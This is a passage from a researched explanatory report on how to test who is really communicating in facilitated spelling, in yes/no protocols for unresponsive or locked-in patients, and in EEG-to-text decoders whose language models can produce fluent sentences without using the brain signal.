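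Supporters and critics also disagree about individual cases. Jaswal names Jordyn Zimmerman as someone who types independently, and a questioner at a 2025 conference cited Zimmerman and Danny Whitty as people who had used assisted methods and become independent. Beals replies in *ASHA 2025* that Zimmerman never used any form of facilitated communication, and that she herself has never seen a video of Whitty independently typing a spontaneous answer to an unrehearsed question. Connie Kasari, an autism researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, took a more useful approach. She says that when she helped organize a research symposium, she vetted two nonspeaking participants through long online conversations with no facilitator present.

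A person who types alone today may have had a partner who wrote their messages five years ago. That person's success also doesn't show who is writing for someone who still needs a partner, or how much the method helped. People who learn to type often receive other teaching, and the nine participants in the eye-tracking study had averaged more than 13 years of speech therapy before they began using a letter board. To measure the method's effect, researchers would need to compare similar learners who received different kinds of teaching.

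The change from assisted to independent typing could help show who is writing. KFF Health News describes Noah Simmons, a 17-year-old who often got lost when his mother stopped prompting him or holding the board. She says he is anxious and has trouble controlling his body. By holding the board, she may have given him support he needed or cued the letters. Putting the board on a stand while she sat beside him in silence would remove two of the cues but let him keep her company. If he could then write as before, the case for his authorship would be stronger, though she would still need to be unaware of the answer.

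### The dispute over the missing tests

In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that could show who was writing, and required each study to include a controlled message-passing test. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that they found 5,856 records and none met their criteria. An earlier search by Schlosser and colleagues had found no controlled message-passing test of the Rapid Prompting Method among 108 studies.

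Jaswal objects that these criteria excluded eye-tracking, movement analysis and stylistic analysis, which are standard methods in related fields. He compares the review to a search for studies of whether six-month-old babies reach for hidden objects. Finding none would not show that babies lack awareness that hidden objects still exist, because researchers have demonstrated that awareness in other ways. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026), which prints his full comment, adds that the reviewers predicted in their protocol that they would find few or no studies.

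The result was unlikely to surprise the reviewers, but that does not make it wrong. Jaswal's comparison with studies of how long babies look at something also supports him less than it seems. Those studies change what the babies see and check whether their looking changes. The eye-tracking study of spellers never varied what the partner knew.

A review that finds no eligible studies shows that the tests are missing, not that spellers have failed them. Schlosser and colleagues still recommend that people stop using these methods until studies have established authorship. They also base this on the methods' similarity to facilitated communication and on a judgement that false messages do more harm than missed ones. Someone more worried about silencing a capable person could accept the review's findings without agreeing with its recommendation.

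The reviewers' opponents also want more research, but of a different kind. In *Why We Need to Study Assisted Methods to Teach Typing*, a commentary published in *Autism Research* in January, Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence of influence during training does not show that influence always occurs. They want to learn how successful spellers became independent and whom the methods suit. "More message passing studies are not what we have in mind," they write. Beals, Hemsley and colleagues (2026) challenged the commentary in May in *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*, and Jaswal and colleagues responded with *Independent typers exist* (2026).

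Studying how people become independent is worthwhile, but it could take years and would not help anyone decide whether to believe a message today. That decision matters most when the message concerns medical treatment or abuse.

One message-passing study was nearly published in 2018. According to The Transmitter, a mother who facilitated for her son withdrew her consent because she thought readers could identify her. She had told others she was taking part in what was supposed to be a larger study, but the researchers were now publishing it as a case study. A surviving abstract reports blinded and unblinded tests and no evidence of authentic communication. The study covered only one pair, so its result is weak evidence about other spellers.

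*News Roundup Part II, January-July 2026* (2026), a critic's survey of press coverage, describes a more recent informal test with a mixed result. A Wall Street Journal reporter showed a boy three short words while his facilitator was out of the room. When the facilitator returned, the boy spelled one of them, "OLIVE", correctly. If nobody gave the word away, this is real evidence that the information came from him, because a facilitator would be unlikely to guess it. But copying a printed word from memory takes less language skill than naming a picture of an olive, and he might have managed it without a facilitator.

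David Amaral, the editor who invited the January commentary, takes a position between the two camps. He suspects that assisted spelling works for a subset of autistic people, partly because he saw little or no manipulation when he watched spellers at a conference. He admits that this is only anecdotal. Observers of facilitated communication had similar impressions. But he calls message passing "a very reasonable strategy" and wants researchers to test enough people to find those for whom spelling works. If one speller in ten could pass, a study of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one who could. The researchers would have to report results for each person, since an average could hide the few who passed.

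Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, is running blinded tests of assisted spelling, but the New York Times article gives no results. She is also using scalp electrodes to look for signs that nonspeaking people understand speech. Autism Eye reports that her team compares brain responses to sentences that make sense with responses to sentences that don't. A clear difference in someone's responses would be a strong reason to keep looking for a way to communicate with them, but it would not show who wrote the messages on their letter board.

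## Yes/no protocols for patients who cannot speak

Some people with severe brain injuries can move only an eyelid or a thumb, so they can't point at letters. Clinicians usually ask them yes/no questions instead. Somebody has to decide whether a twitch was an answer, and that person usually knows which answer would be correct. Careful clinicians therefore start with *known-answer questions*, whose answers they can check, and ask about the patient's wishes only after the patient has answered those reliably.

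### Awareness without speech

A person with *locked-in syndrome* is conscious but almost completely paralysed, typically because of a stroke in the brainstem. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* explains that these patients can communicate only by moving their eyes or eyelids. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, can eventually take away eye movements too, leaving the patient in the *completely locked-in state*. A patient in this state cannot communicate without technology, so a bedside examination cannot establish whether they are conscious.

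Other patients have lost some or all of their awareness. In a *vegetative state*, also known as unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, people open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. In a *minimally conscious state*, they show signs of awareness that come and go. A patient may follow a mirror with their eyes, or obey a command one day and not the next. Non-expert teams may mistake up to 40% of minimally conscious patients for vegetative ones, according to the same article. *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* describes one such mistake, which specialists investigated by examining the patient seven times in a week.

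Other patients do nothing when asked to move, but their brain activity changes when someone asks them to imagine moving. Researchers call this *cognitive motor dissociation*, or covert awareness.

### From a movement to an answer

The best-established bedside test is part of the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), which *Clinical Validation of the SECONDs Tool for Evaluating Disorders of Consciousness* (October 2025) calls the gold standard. *Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Administration and Scoring Guidelines* (Giacino, Bodien and Chatelle, 2020) tells the examiner to watch the patient for a minute before asking for anything, and then to choose a movement the patient can physically make but rarely makes spontaneously.

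If a patient's thumb twitches twice a minute on average, a twitch will fall within a 10-second response period by chance about 28% of the time. A patient who understands nothing would then seem to obey at least three of four commands in about 7% of tests. If the thumb twitches only once every five minutes, the 7% drops to about 0.01%.

A movement at the right moment may still be automatic. If the examiner waves and asks the patient to do the same, a patient who waves might only be copying. The examiner therefore also waves while telling the patient to hold still. If the patient waves both times, the examiner records an automatic response.

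The movement then needs a fixed meaning. *Comparison of tactile, auditory, and visual modality for brain-computer interface use* describes a locked-in Italian woman who looked up for "yes" and down for "no". *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a riskier code used by the family of a man in Germany with ALS. They took any visible eye movement as "yes" and no movement as "no", so if he fell asleep, he would appear to answer "no" to every question. The clinician should write the code down before asking the first question. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that a raised eyebrow counted, especially when it gives the expected answer.

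The known-answer questions come next. The CRS-R has six, all about what is happening at that moment. For example, the examiner touches their own nose and asks, "Am I touching my ear right now?" A second set uses sounds, for patients who cannot see well. The patient doesn't have to remember anything about their life, and the examiner doesn't need family records to check the answers.

About half the correct answers should be "yes" and half "no", in random order. If all six were "yes", a patient who could only nod would get a perfect score. A predictable order would have a similar weakness, because some patients might simply alternate. Under the University of Liège's 2022 instructions for SECONDs, a shorter scale, the examiner asks "Am I touching your face?" once while touching the patient's face and once while not. This is a small version of the counterfactual test, because the wording stays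 the same but the patient's answer should change with the facts.

On the CRS-R, a patient has *functional* communication if they answer all six questions clearly, correctly and within 10 seconds. Clear answers to at least two questions, right or wrong, count as *intentional* communication. The patient is evidently trying to respond, but nobody can rely on what the responses mean.

The examiner should not give credit for a doubtful movement. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Coma Recovery Scale* (2020) suggests asking whether nine out of ten observers would agree that the patient responded. This limits wishful scoring, but the examiner still knows the right answer while judging the movement, as Hans's questioner did. Examiners tend to agree closely on CRS-R scores, but that may be partly because they share expectations. A team could rule this out by filming the patient and asking a colleague to score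 the video without hearing the questions.

Patients fluctuate, so finding their best level may take up to five assessments. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab recommends continuing with the scale until a patient gives reliable yes/no answers, obeys commands consistently and stays attentive in three consecutive examinations over two weeks. The clinician can then ask open questions, ideally mixing in a few with known answers, because a patient who answered well one day may be too drowsy the next.

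### How often guessing succeeds

Someone who answers at random has a one in two chance of getting each question right and a 1/64 chance (1.6%) of getting all six right. Allowing one mistake makes passing by luck seven times as likely, at 7/64 (11%), because there are six ways to get exactly one question wrong.

Luck matters more when a hospital screens many people. Suppose it tests 50 patients who are all guessing. Each has a 63/64 chance of getting at least one of the six answers wrong, so the chance that all 50 do is (63/64)^50, or 46%. That leaves a 54% chance that at least one patient gets a perfect score. If the hospital then publishes that patient's case without mentioning the other 49, readers will find it far more convincing than they should.

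If a patient is tested repeatedly and only the best day counts, guessing is more likely to produce a pass. A patient who guesses on five different days has a 7.6% chance of at least one perfect score. Requiring a perfect score in both of two sessions lowers a guesser's chance of passing to 1 in 4,096, and the chance that any of 50 guessers passes is about 1.2%. SECONDs similarly requires a patient to answer all five questions correctly in two consecutive assessments before the examiner diagnoses emergence from the minimally conscious state.

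But strict rules also fail people who are really answering. A patient may know every answer and still have a weak movement that the examiner sometimes misreads:

| Rule for passing | Patient who guesses | Patient whose answers come through 80% of the time | Patient whose answers come through 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1.6% | 26% | 53% |
| At least 5 of 6 | 11% | 66% | 89% |
| 6 of 6, twice in a row | 0.02% | 7% | 28% |
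| At least 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 63% | 96% |

A longer test does better on both counts. Requiring 16 correct answers out of 20 lets through fewer guessers than requiring six out of six, and it passes nearly everyone whose answers come through 90% of the time. Twenty questions may exhaust someone with a brain injury, but the clinician can spread them over several short sessions. The clinician has to fix the number of questions in advance, though, or they may be tempted to stop when the score looks good.

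A patient who is guessing is as unlikely to get all six questions wrong as to get all six right, so a score of zero may mean that the patient understood the questions but mixed up the signals for "yes" and "no". The clinician should explain the code again and ask a new set of questions. Reversing the old answers and counting them as a pass would double the chance of passing by luck.

### Answers from brain activity

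In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who was in a vegetative state five months after a traffic accident. They placed her in a functional MRI scanner, which shows changes in blood oxygen across the brain. In some 30-second periods they asked her to imagine playing tennis, and in others to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. Her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movements, and imagining the house activated areas people use to find their way around.

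Critics suggested that hearing the words "tennis" and "house" might have produced these patterns automatically. Owen's team replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that further data and earlier imaging research ruled this out, and that awareness was the simplest explanation. Two of the critics had proposed a control, quoted in Ropper's *Cogito ergo sum by MRI* (2010), that would compare "imagine playing tennis" with "do not imagine playing tennis". Both instructions contain "tennis", so a person would have to understand the whole sentence to respond to them differently.

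In 2010, Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues scanned 54 patients, 23 diagnosed as being in a vegetative state and 31 in a minimally conscious state. Five could produce the right patterns of brain activity on request. The researchers then asked one man, previously diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, questions such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He was to imagine tennis for one answer and his home for the other. The cue to begin was always the word "answer", so it could not have determined which pattern appeared.

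The scans matched the true answer to five of the six questions and showed no usable response to the sixth. With 16 healthy volunteers, the method got every answer right. Five out of five would happen by luck once in 32 attempts, so this is good evidence for one patient, though he would have fallen short of the six out of six that the CRS-R requires. Nobody managed to communicate with him at the bedside.

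The largest study so far tested whether patients could follow commands, which is easier than answering questions. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined data on 353 adults from six centres. The patients heard instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" or "open and close your hand" while researchers recorded functional MRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which measures electrical activity through the scalp) or both. The researchers used automated methods to detect responses, and the bedside examiners did not know the results.

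In Bodien and colleagues' study, 60 of the 241 patients (25%) who showed no response to commands at the bedside responded on at least one of the brain tests. *Can she hear me?*, an article from May 2026, applies the figure "up to one in four" to patients diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. But the 241 also included minimally conscious patients who showed other signs of awareness. The study's percentages imply that about one in five of the patients in a coma or vegetative state responded on the brain tests, and about one in three of the minimally conscious patients.

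Among the 112 patients who obeyed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) responded on a brain test. A lack of response is therefore weak evidence that someone is unaware. Suppose the tests detect 38% of people who can follow commands and give false positives for 5% of those who cannot. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.95, or 0.65. It would lower a 25% probability of awareness only to about 18%. A positive result has a ratio of 7.6 and would raise the same probability to about 72%.

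The 5% rate is an assumption, and the true rate probably differed between centres, whose share of covertly aware patients ranged from 2% to 45%. Functional MRI and EEG also agreed little better than chance on which patients responded. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness fluctuates or that the two methods measure different things. Occasional false positives would also lower the agreement, so a response would be much more convincing if it appeared again on another day.

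*Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who covertly follow commands from those whose brains process language but who show no evidence of doing so consciously. A patient in the second group might react strongly to a question yet be unable to answer it.

### Rom Houben's messages

The best-known failure in this field also began with brain scans. Doctors diagnosed Rom Houben, a Belgian man, as vegetative after a car accident in 1983. About 23 years later, the neurologist Steven Laureys found signs of consciousness on Houben's scans. According to Skeptical Inquirer (2010), Laureys said that Houben first answered yes/no questions by pressing buttons with his toes, but spasms made this unreliable. A facilitator then began to support his hand at a keyboard, and long, eloquent sentences appeared, which newspapers around the world printed in November 2009.

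Laureys had tried a known-answer test by showing Houben his car keys, and the typed answer was "key". He told *The Times* that he had been alone with Houben when he showed him objects. KPBS's *Story Of Book-Writing Coma Patient Debunked* (2010) reports that after the story was discredited, he said the facilitator might have been in the room and seen the keys. When he tried to repeat the test with the same facilitator, he got typed replies such as "You don't trust me", so he could not reach a conclusion. Houben seemed to change his mind about being tested once a different facilitator was supporting his hand.

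In February 2010 members of SKEPP, a Belgian sceptics' society, sent this second facilitator out of the room, showed Houben a word and read it aloud several times. When she came back, the typing produced a correctly spelled word, but the wrong one. The same thing happened with a simple drawing. When they hid the keyboard from her in the middle of an answer, the typing turned to gibberish. One of Laureys's assistants then played words to Houben through headphones, and none of them appeared in the typing.

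Laureys also ran his own tests. Respectful Insolence (2010), a medical blog, quotes *Der Spiegel*'s report that his team presented Houben with 15 objects and words, either shown or spoken, with no therapist present. One was an apple, which Houben failed to identify. Laureys reported that two of three patients, including Houben, had failed. He maintained that facilitation had worked for another patient, but Skeptical Inquirer notes that he declined to give details.

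ABC News' *Words of Man Thought to be 'Vegetable' Were False* reports that Houben's doctors still considered the vegetative diagnosis wrong because of the activity on his scans. If he was aware, he had to listen to other people's sentences being attributed to him and could not object.

### The claim about completely locked-in patients

In February 2010, Der Spiegel (2010) reported that the Liège researchers hoped to reach Houben with a technique from the laboratory of Niels Birbaumer, a neuroscientist in Tübingen. *Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG*, a September 2025 paper, credits Birbaumer's group with the first brain-controlled speller for locked-in patients with ALS, in the late 1990s. But by 2010 nobody had got such systems to work for people who were completely locked in.

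In *Brain-Computer Interface-Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (2017), Chaudhary, Xia, senior author Birbaumer and colleagues reported communicating with four patients with ALS, two permanently in the completely locked-in state and two entering it. The patients apparently learned to answer yes/no questions through changes in blood oxygen, which sensors on the head measured with near-infrared light. The team began with personal questions whose answers they knew, then asked open ones. PLOS published a blog post saying that the patients answered questions about their quality of life very positively. Birbaumer hoped that as a result more patients would "decide for life" when choosing whether to accept a ventilator.

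Martin Spüler, a computer scientist in Tübingen, reanalysed the published data in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (2019). He trained a program on nine tenths of each day's recordings and tested whether it could distinguish "yes" from "no" in the remaining tenth. It was right 49.4% of the time on average, and it was not significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days.

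He also found out why the original statistics had looked so good. The recordings came from 20 channels on the same head, and their signals rose and fell together. If a patient's blood oxygen happened to be a little higher during a few "yes" questions, most of the channels would show the rise. The 2017 team averaged over the questions and sessions, then treated the channels as separate evidence, so one chance rise could be counted many times.

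Spüler checked this by labelling the questions "yes" and "no" at random. Any real difference between the answers should then disappear, but the original method still gave a significant difference in all 10 of his shuffles. When he averaged over the channels first, the difference between the real "yes" and "no" questions was not significant for any patient.

Some of the data were missing, and Spüler could not explain how the team had reported accuracies above 70% during the sessions. Two official investigations followed. Discover's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer* lists the concerns of the University of Tübingen's commission, which included selective use of data, missing data and undisclosed computer scripts. The journal's editors withdrew the paper in December. Their notice, *Retraction* (2019), cites findings by the university and Germany's main research funder that scientific misconduct had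 occurred. Neither institution commented on the underlying method. The authors declined to sign the notice and stood by their results.

The team had asked known-answer questions, as a sound protocol requires, but these could not protect patients from a faulty analysis of the answers. The cheerful replies about quality of life could not show whether the analysis was sound either, because contented patients and a decoder biased towards "yes" would both produce them. A reader with ALS might have considered those replies when deciding whether to go on a ventilator.

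Spüler concluded that there was no sound evidence that anyone in the completely locked-in state had communicated. He did not discuss *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis*, a 2018 study of three people with late-stage ALS who controlled a system by attending to flickering lights. Their median accuracy over 27 months was 83.3%. One became completely locked in during the study but still used the system accurately and answered yes/no questions with it. This is only one patient, but the case suggests that some people can still answer questions after losing all movement.

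### Spelling with a tone

In March 2019, surgeons placed two sets of 64 electrodes in the brain of the man with ALS whose family had read his eye movements. He was losing those movements too. Ujwal Chaudhary and Birbaumer, both authors of the retracted paper, worked with him alongside researchers from several other institutions. For almost three months, they asked him yes/no questions with known answers and told him to imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, but his brain activity did not differ reliably enough to use.

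On day 86 the researchers began using a computer to turn the activity of a few neurons into a tone, which rose in pitch when they fired faster. The patient learned to raise the tone for "yes" and lower it for "no", and to hold it there for about half a second. By day 106 he could spell by accepting or rejecting groups of letters, and then single letters, as a synthetic voice read them out.

Each day began with a test in which the computer played high and low target tones, typically 10 of each in mixed order, and the patient had to match them. The researchers usually let him go on to spelling only if he got at least 80% right. In the blocks just before spelling, he matched 4,936 of 5,700 targets, or 86.6%. That figure slightly overstates his accuracy, because bad blocks were often not followed by spelling and so were left out. But he got 16 or more out of 20 in more than 200 of the 1,176 blocks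 that Chaudhary and colleagues report, whereas someone guessing would do so in about 0.6% of them, or roughly seven.

The spelling was much less dependable. On the first three days he correctly copied his own name and those of his wife and son. After that he attempted to spell on just over 100 days and produced intelligible text on 44, at about one character a minute. He asked for soup, a different head position and an album by the rock band Tool, and he invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*.

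Three of the paper's authors judged which messages were intelligible, and they had to read some of them generously. For example, they read "kop?f immerlqz gerad" as "head always straight". Anyone who repairs a garbled message may fill the gaps with what they expect the man to want, so raters who knew nothing about him would have been a stricter check. Still, even a generous reader would be unlikely to find *Robin Hood* in random letters. Intelligible text also tended to follow better scores on the tone test, as one would expect if both depended on his control of the signal.

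This is the strongest evidence here that a completely locked-in person can express wishes of their own, despite the history of two of the researchers. The software chose each letter by comparing his brain activity with thresholds set before he began to spell, so nobody in the room had to interpret a movement. But it is a single case, and experts had to recalibrate the system frequently. Implants can be more practical for people who have lost less function. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a review from February 2026, describes a person with late-stage ALS who used one independently at home for about seven years.

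### Silence and inconsistent answers

When a patient does not respond, clinicians first have to ask whether the patient could be tested. The patient may be deaf, sedated, paralysed or asleep, may have lost language to aphasia, or may not speak the examiner's language. *CRSR-FAST Administration and Scoring Manual*, Bodien and Giacino's guide to a faster version of the scale, gives examiners a code for each of several such reasons. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab tells examiners to leave an item blank, not enter a zero, when it cannot be tested. The next doctor would take a zero to mean that the patient had a fair chance to respond and did not.

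A patient who does not respond to "Are you in pain?" may be comfortable or may have drifted off, so silence does not count as a "no". The clinician can immediately ask a question with a known answer and, if that also gets no response, treat the pain question as unanswered. A patient who could be in pain may still need treatment, but the notes should record the decision to treat as the clinician's judgement, not the patient's reply.

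Inconsistent answers call for more testing. A patient who gets four of six right could easily be guessing, since guessing produces four or more correct answers about a third of the time. The clinician can ask more questions, try at another time of day, or look for a stronger movement. For patients with puzzling results, such as someone who obeys commands but does not react to anything visual, Shirley Ryan AbilityLab recommends designing an individual experiment to investigate that result. Brain imaging is another option if doubt persists.

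Relatives and staff may be tempted to keep the answers that make sense to them and blame the others on tiredness. The answers they kept would then match their expectations, whatever the patient meant. Whether an answer counts must not depend on whether it is "yes" or "no".

### Decisions about treatment

A patient who correctly signals that the examiner is not touching their ear has understood a short sentence and conveyed an answer. Deciding whether to go on living with a ventilator requires much more. Clinicians who assess *decision-making capacity* generally check whether the patient can understand the relevant facts, appreciate that these apply to their own situation, reason about the options and express a choice. Known-answer questions like those in the CRS-R mostly test whether the patient can express an answer at all.

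According to the scale's guidance, patients who reach the top of it may still be confused. A patient could get six out of six and not know where they are or what has happened to them. Shirley Ryan AbilityLab recommends following the scale with the Confusion Assessment Protocol, which tests thinking and orientation in people who can already answer questions.

Patients who cannot speak may still have decision-making capacity. Voity, Lopez and colleagues (2024) note in *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* that cognitive function varies among locked-in patients and needs to be evaluated. Some patients can spell out their reasons letter by letter, and a clinician can then assess their thinking much as with anyone else.

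It is harder to infer what patients want when they can answer only "yes" or "no". Suppose a patient's answers about stopping treatment come through correctly 90% of the time. If the clinician asks three times and gets the same reply each time, the odds are 729 to 1 that the patient meant to give that reply, provided that the errors are independent and neither answer was more likely to begin with. But those odds concern only whether the clinician has read the reply correctly, not whether the patient understood the question or would answer the same way next week.

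The clinician also chooses the questions, which limits what the patient can say. Someone who wants to stay on the ventilator until a daughter arrives from abroad, and then stop, cannot say so unless somebody thinks to ask. The patient would sincerely answer "no" to stopping now, and the doctors could read that answer correctly and still misunderstand what the patient wants.

Clinicians can reduce these problems by asking known-answer questions about the decision itself, such as "Can you breathe without this machine?" They can also ask about the choice both ways, first with "Do you want us to stop the machine?" and later with "Do you want us to keep it on?" A patient who says "yes" to both has not made a clear choice. A second clinician should repeat the questions on other days, after checking for treatable causes of distress or confusion such as pain, depression and sedation.

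The man who spelled with a tone had agreed to brain surgery while he could still answer with his eyes. Two doctors visited him at home and discussed his wishes at length with his wife and sister, who were legally responsible for him and gave written permission. A family judge then read the documents, visited him and allowed the operation.

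## Brain decoders and communication aids that complete the message

The man who spelled with a tone produced about one character a minute. At that speed, "I want to see my sister" takes about 23 minutes. A *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words, could suggest the rest of the sentence after the first few letters. Engineers therefore build language models into brain decoders and typing aids. Their output is usually fluent, even when the person's signal contributed nothing to it.

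### How a language model fills in a weak signal

Many decoders score each candidate word on how well it fits the signal and, using a language model, on how likely it is to follow the preceding words. They combine the two scores much as Bayes' rule combines a likelihood ratio with a prior, with the language model's score serving as the prior.

Suppose a woman is trying to say "I want to see my solicitor". After "I want to see my", the decoder's language model rates "sister" 50 times as likely as "solicitor". Her brain signal favours "solicitor" by only 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 50/4, or 12.5 to 1, for "sister", and the decoder prints that. If her signal had favoured "solicitor" by 200 to 1, the decoder would have printed the right word. If the electrodes had come loose and the signal had favoured neither word, the decoder would still have printed the equally fluent sentence "I want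 to see my sister".

The mistake can also affect later words. Once "sister" is on the screen, the language model uses it to predict what comes next, so "this weekend" becomes more likely and "about my will" less likely. Similarly, the facilitator who had read "WAT" expected an E. A reader can tell from a smooth, sensible sentence that the language model is good, but not how much of the sentence came from the woman.

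Other decoders do not keep the two scores separate. Engineers train a single network to produce the right sentence from the brain recording. If the other words in a sentence predict a word better than a noisy recording does, the network may learn to ignore the recording, and this will not be apparent from its output.

### The 2024 audit of EEG-to-text models

In 2022 Zhenhailong Wang and Heng Ji connected an EEG-reading network to BART, an existing language model, and tried to reconstruct sentences that people were reading. They reported about 40% on BLEU-1, a common measure of word overlap. Other teams built on the idea and reached 45%, according to the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026). Jo, Yang and colleagues then tested whether such scores depended on the EEG at all, in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024). Their team included Yiqun Duan, who had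 led one of the earlier systems.

*BLEU*, a metric from machine translation, measures the share of words or short phrases in the output that also occur in the correct text. BLEU-1 counts single words in any order, and reduces the score if the output is too short. If the correct sentence is "the man wants a glass of water" and the decoder prints "the man was a member of parliament", four of the seven words match. The BLEU-1 score is therefore 57%, even though the output doesn't convey that the man wants water.

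The scores also depended on *teacher forcing*. A text generator predicts one word at a time from the words before it. During training, engineers often replace the model's own earlier predictions with the correct words so that it learns faster. Wang and Ji's evaluation also did this during testing. If the model wrongly predicted "needs" after "the man", it was given "wants" instead. By the end it had been given "the man wants a glass of" and could predict "water" with almost no information from the brain signal. A decoder in real use can't get this help, because nobody else knows what the user will say.

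Jo and colleagues used ZuCo, a public collection of EEG and eye-tracking recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. They kept the test sentences out of the training data. They then ran a *noise-input test*, in which they replaced the EEG with random numbers to see whether the output got worse. They did this in training, in testing, in both and in neither. For BART, the BLEU-1 scores on one combination of reading tasks were:

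| Input in training | Input in testing | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31% | 13.69% |
| EEG | Random numbers | 39.34% | 13.87% |
| Random numbers | EEG | 39.67% | 14.05% |
| Random numbers | Random numbers | 39.69% | 14.22% |

The model in the last row never received brain data, and it scored highest in both columns. Teacher forcing nearly tripled the scores, but removing it revealed no benefit from the EEG. The first two rows matter most to a future user, because they show that the same trained decoder did just as well without brain data as with it.

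One sentence people read was "It's not a particularly good film, but neither is it a monsterous one." With teacher forcing, the model that used EEG and the model that used noise produced the same garbled string, which contained "good", "but", "is it" and "one" in the right order. Without teacher forcing, the EEG model produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946", and the noise model produced text about a man who had studied at the University of Virginia. Both had apparently learned that sentences in this collection often begin with "He was".

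The results were similar with Pegasus, another language model. A third, T5, scored slightly higher on EEG (16.6%) than on noise (15.4%) when it was trained on EEG and tested without teacher forcing. The gap was also about one point on a second combination of reading tasks. This difference could come from real signal in the EEG. But on the second combination, a T5 model trained and tested only on noise scored 16.3%, so any effect of real signal is very small.

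The audit covered one kind of model and recordings of people reading, so it does not show that decoding text from EEG is impossible. Yang, Duan and colleagues make the same point; Yang and Duan had both worked on the audit. A journal version, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis*, followed in December 2025.

### Later tests of signal dependence

By 2026 researchers were building decoders specifically to avoid this failure. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own system, SemKey, with a recent competitor, GLIM, and an older model of the kind Jo and colleagues had tested. Without teacher forcing, the older model printed the same sentence for every recording, like the device that always answers "yes". It still got the best BLEU-1 score under standard scoring, 11.9%, compared with 9.0% for SemKey and 7.8% for GLIM.

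SemKey first uses the EEG to estimate a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and how predictable its words are. It then uses these estimates, along with the EEG, to steer a language model. Wang and colleagues measured how many of the *content words*, mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives, each system recovered from real EEG and from noise:

| System | Content words recovered from EEG | Content words recovered from noise |
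|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2.04% | 2.04% |
| GLIM | 1.24% | 0.56% |
| SemKey | 2.71% | 0.04% |

When given noise instead of EEG, SemKey produced gibberish, while GLIM still produced fluent sentences. Gibberish is much safer in a communication aid because a carer can see that something is wrong. But even with real EEG, SemKey missed more than 97% of the content words.

SemKey did better when the researchers compared each output with the correct sentence and 23 others. Its output was closest to the correct sentence 16.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% by chance. Some of that advantage could come from recognizing the type of text. The sentences are either film reviews or factual statements, mostly about people's lives, and a decoder that could identify only the type would be right about 8.3% of the time. It could do this without decoding any meaning, since people read the film reviews as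 a separate task, and SemKey also receives information about the reader and the dataset.

The noise-input test, which replaces a decoder's EEG input with random numbers, is much more informative when a decoder fails it. If the output is just as good with random numbers, the decoder is not using its input. If the output gets worse, the decoder may be picking up the meaning of the text, or only the type of text. Yang, Duan and colleagues point out that the output may also get worse only because random numbers look nothing like the EEG the decoder was trained on. A stricter control would use real EEG from the same person reading a different sentence, much as a message-passing test shows the helper a different picture.

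In *EEGHyena2*, Zhou and Liu (2026) tested an ordinary language model without EEG, giving it the first word of each sentence and the same length limit as their decoder. It scored 20.8% on BLEU-1, compared with 21.4% for the decoder with EEG. Beyond the first word, every method they tested recovered fewer than 3% of the content words, and the language model recovered slightly more than the decoder.

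In one of their examples, the reader was looking at a sentence from a scathing review of the film *Men in Black II*. The EEG stage gave its highest scores to words such as "unwatchable", "shapeless" and "unimaginative", none of which was in the sentence. The words the person did read ranked between 30th and 7,301st out of 23,890, except for a few that were not on the list. Zhou and Liu think the EEG mostly identified the reader, the task and the type of text. The decoder then wrote a plausible review with few of the right content words.

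The EEG still made some difference. When Zhou and Liu replaced the evidence from each recording in a second dataset with an average from the training data, and left the rest of the decoder unchanged, a score for matching words in the right order fell from 10.5% to 7.9%. They suspect that the EEG affected the form of the sentences more than their content.

*Brain-CLIPLM* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on an easier task. The system uses EEG to choose a few keywords from a list of 100, and a language model then writes a sentence around them. With five keywords, the sentence the person had read was among the five closest matches in a pool of 300 to 400 sentences 67.6% of the time, compared with under 2% by chance. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers substituted random keywords, so the language model could not have achieved this result on its own.

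But the language model also received similar sentences retrieved from the full collection, which included the sentence the person was reading. Someone who wants to say something new has no such collection to draw on. The random-keyword control changed only the keywords, not the recordings. Feeding noise into the stage that chooses the keywords would test more directly whether they came from the brain.

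A decoder's advantage over noise can be more revealing than its score. Yang, Duan and colleagues report a comparison of three systems that reconstruct speech a person is hearing from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The scores show how similar the output was in meaning to 172 sentences that one participant heard:

| System | Score with MEG | Score with noise | Difference |
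|---|---|---|---|
| Brain2Semantics2Text | 0.830 | 0.819 | 0.011 |
| BrainECHO | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.003 |
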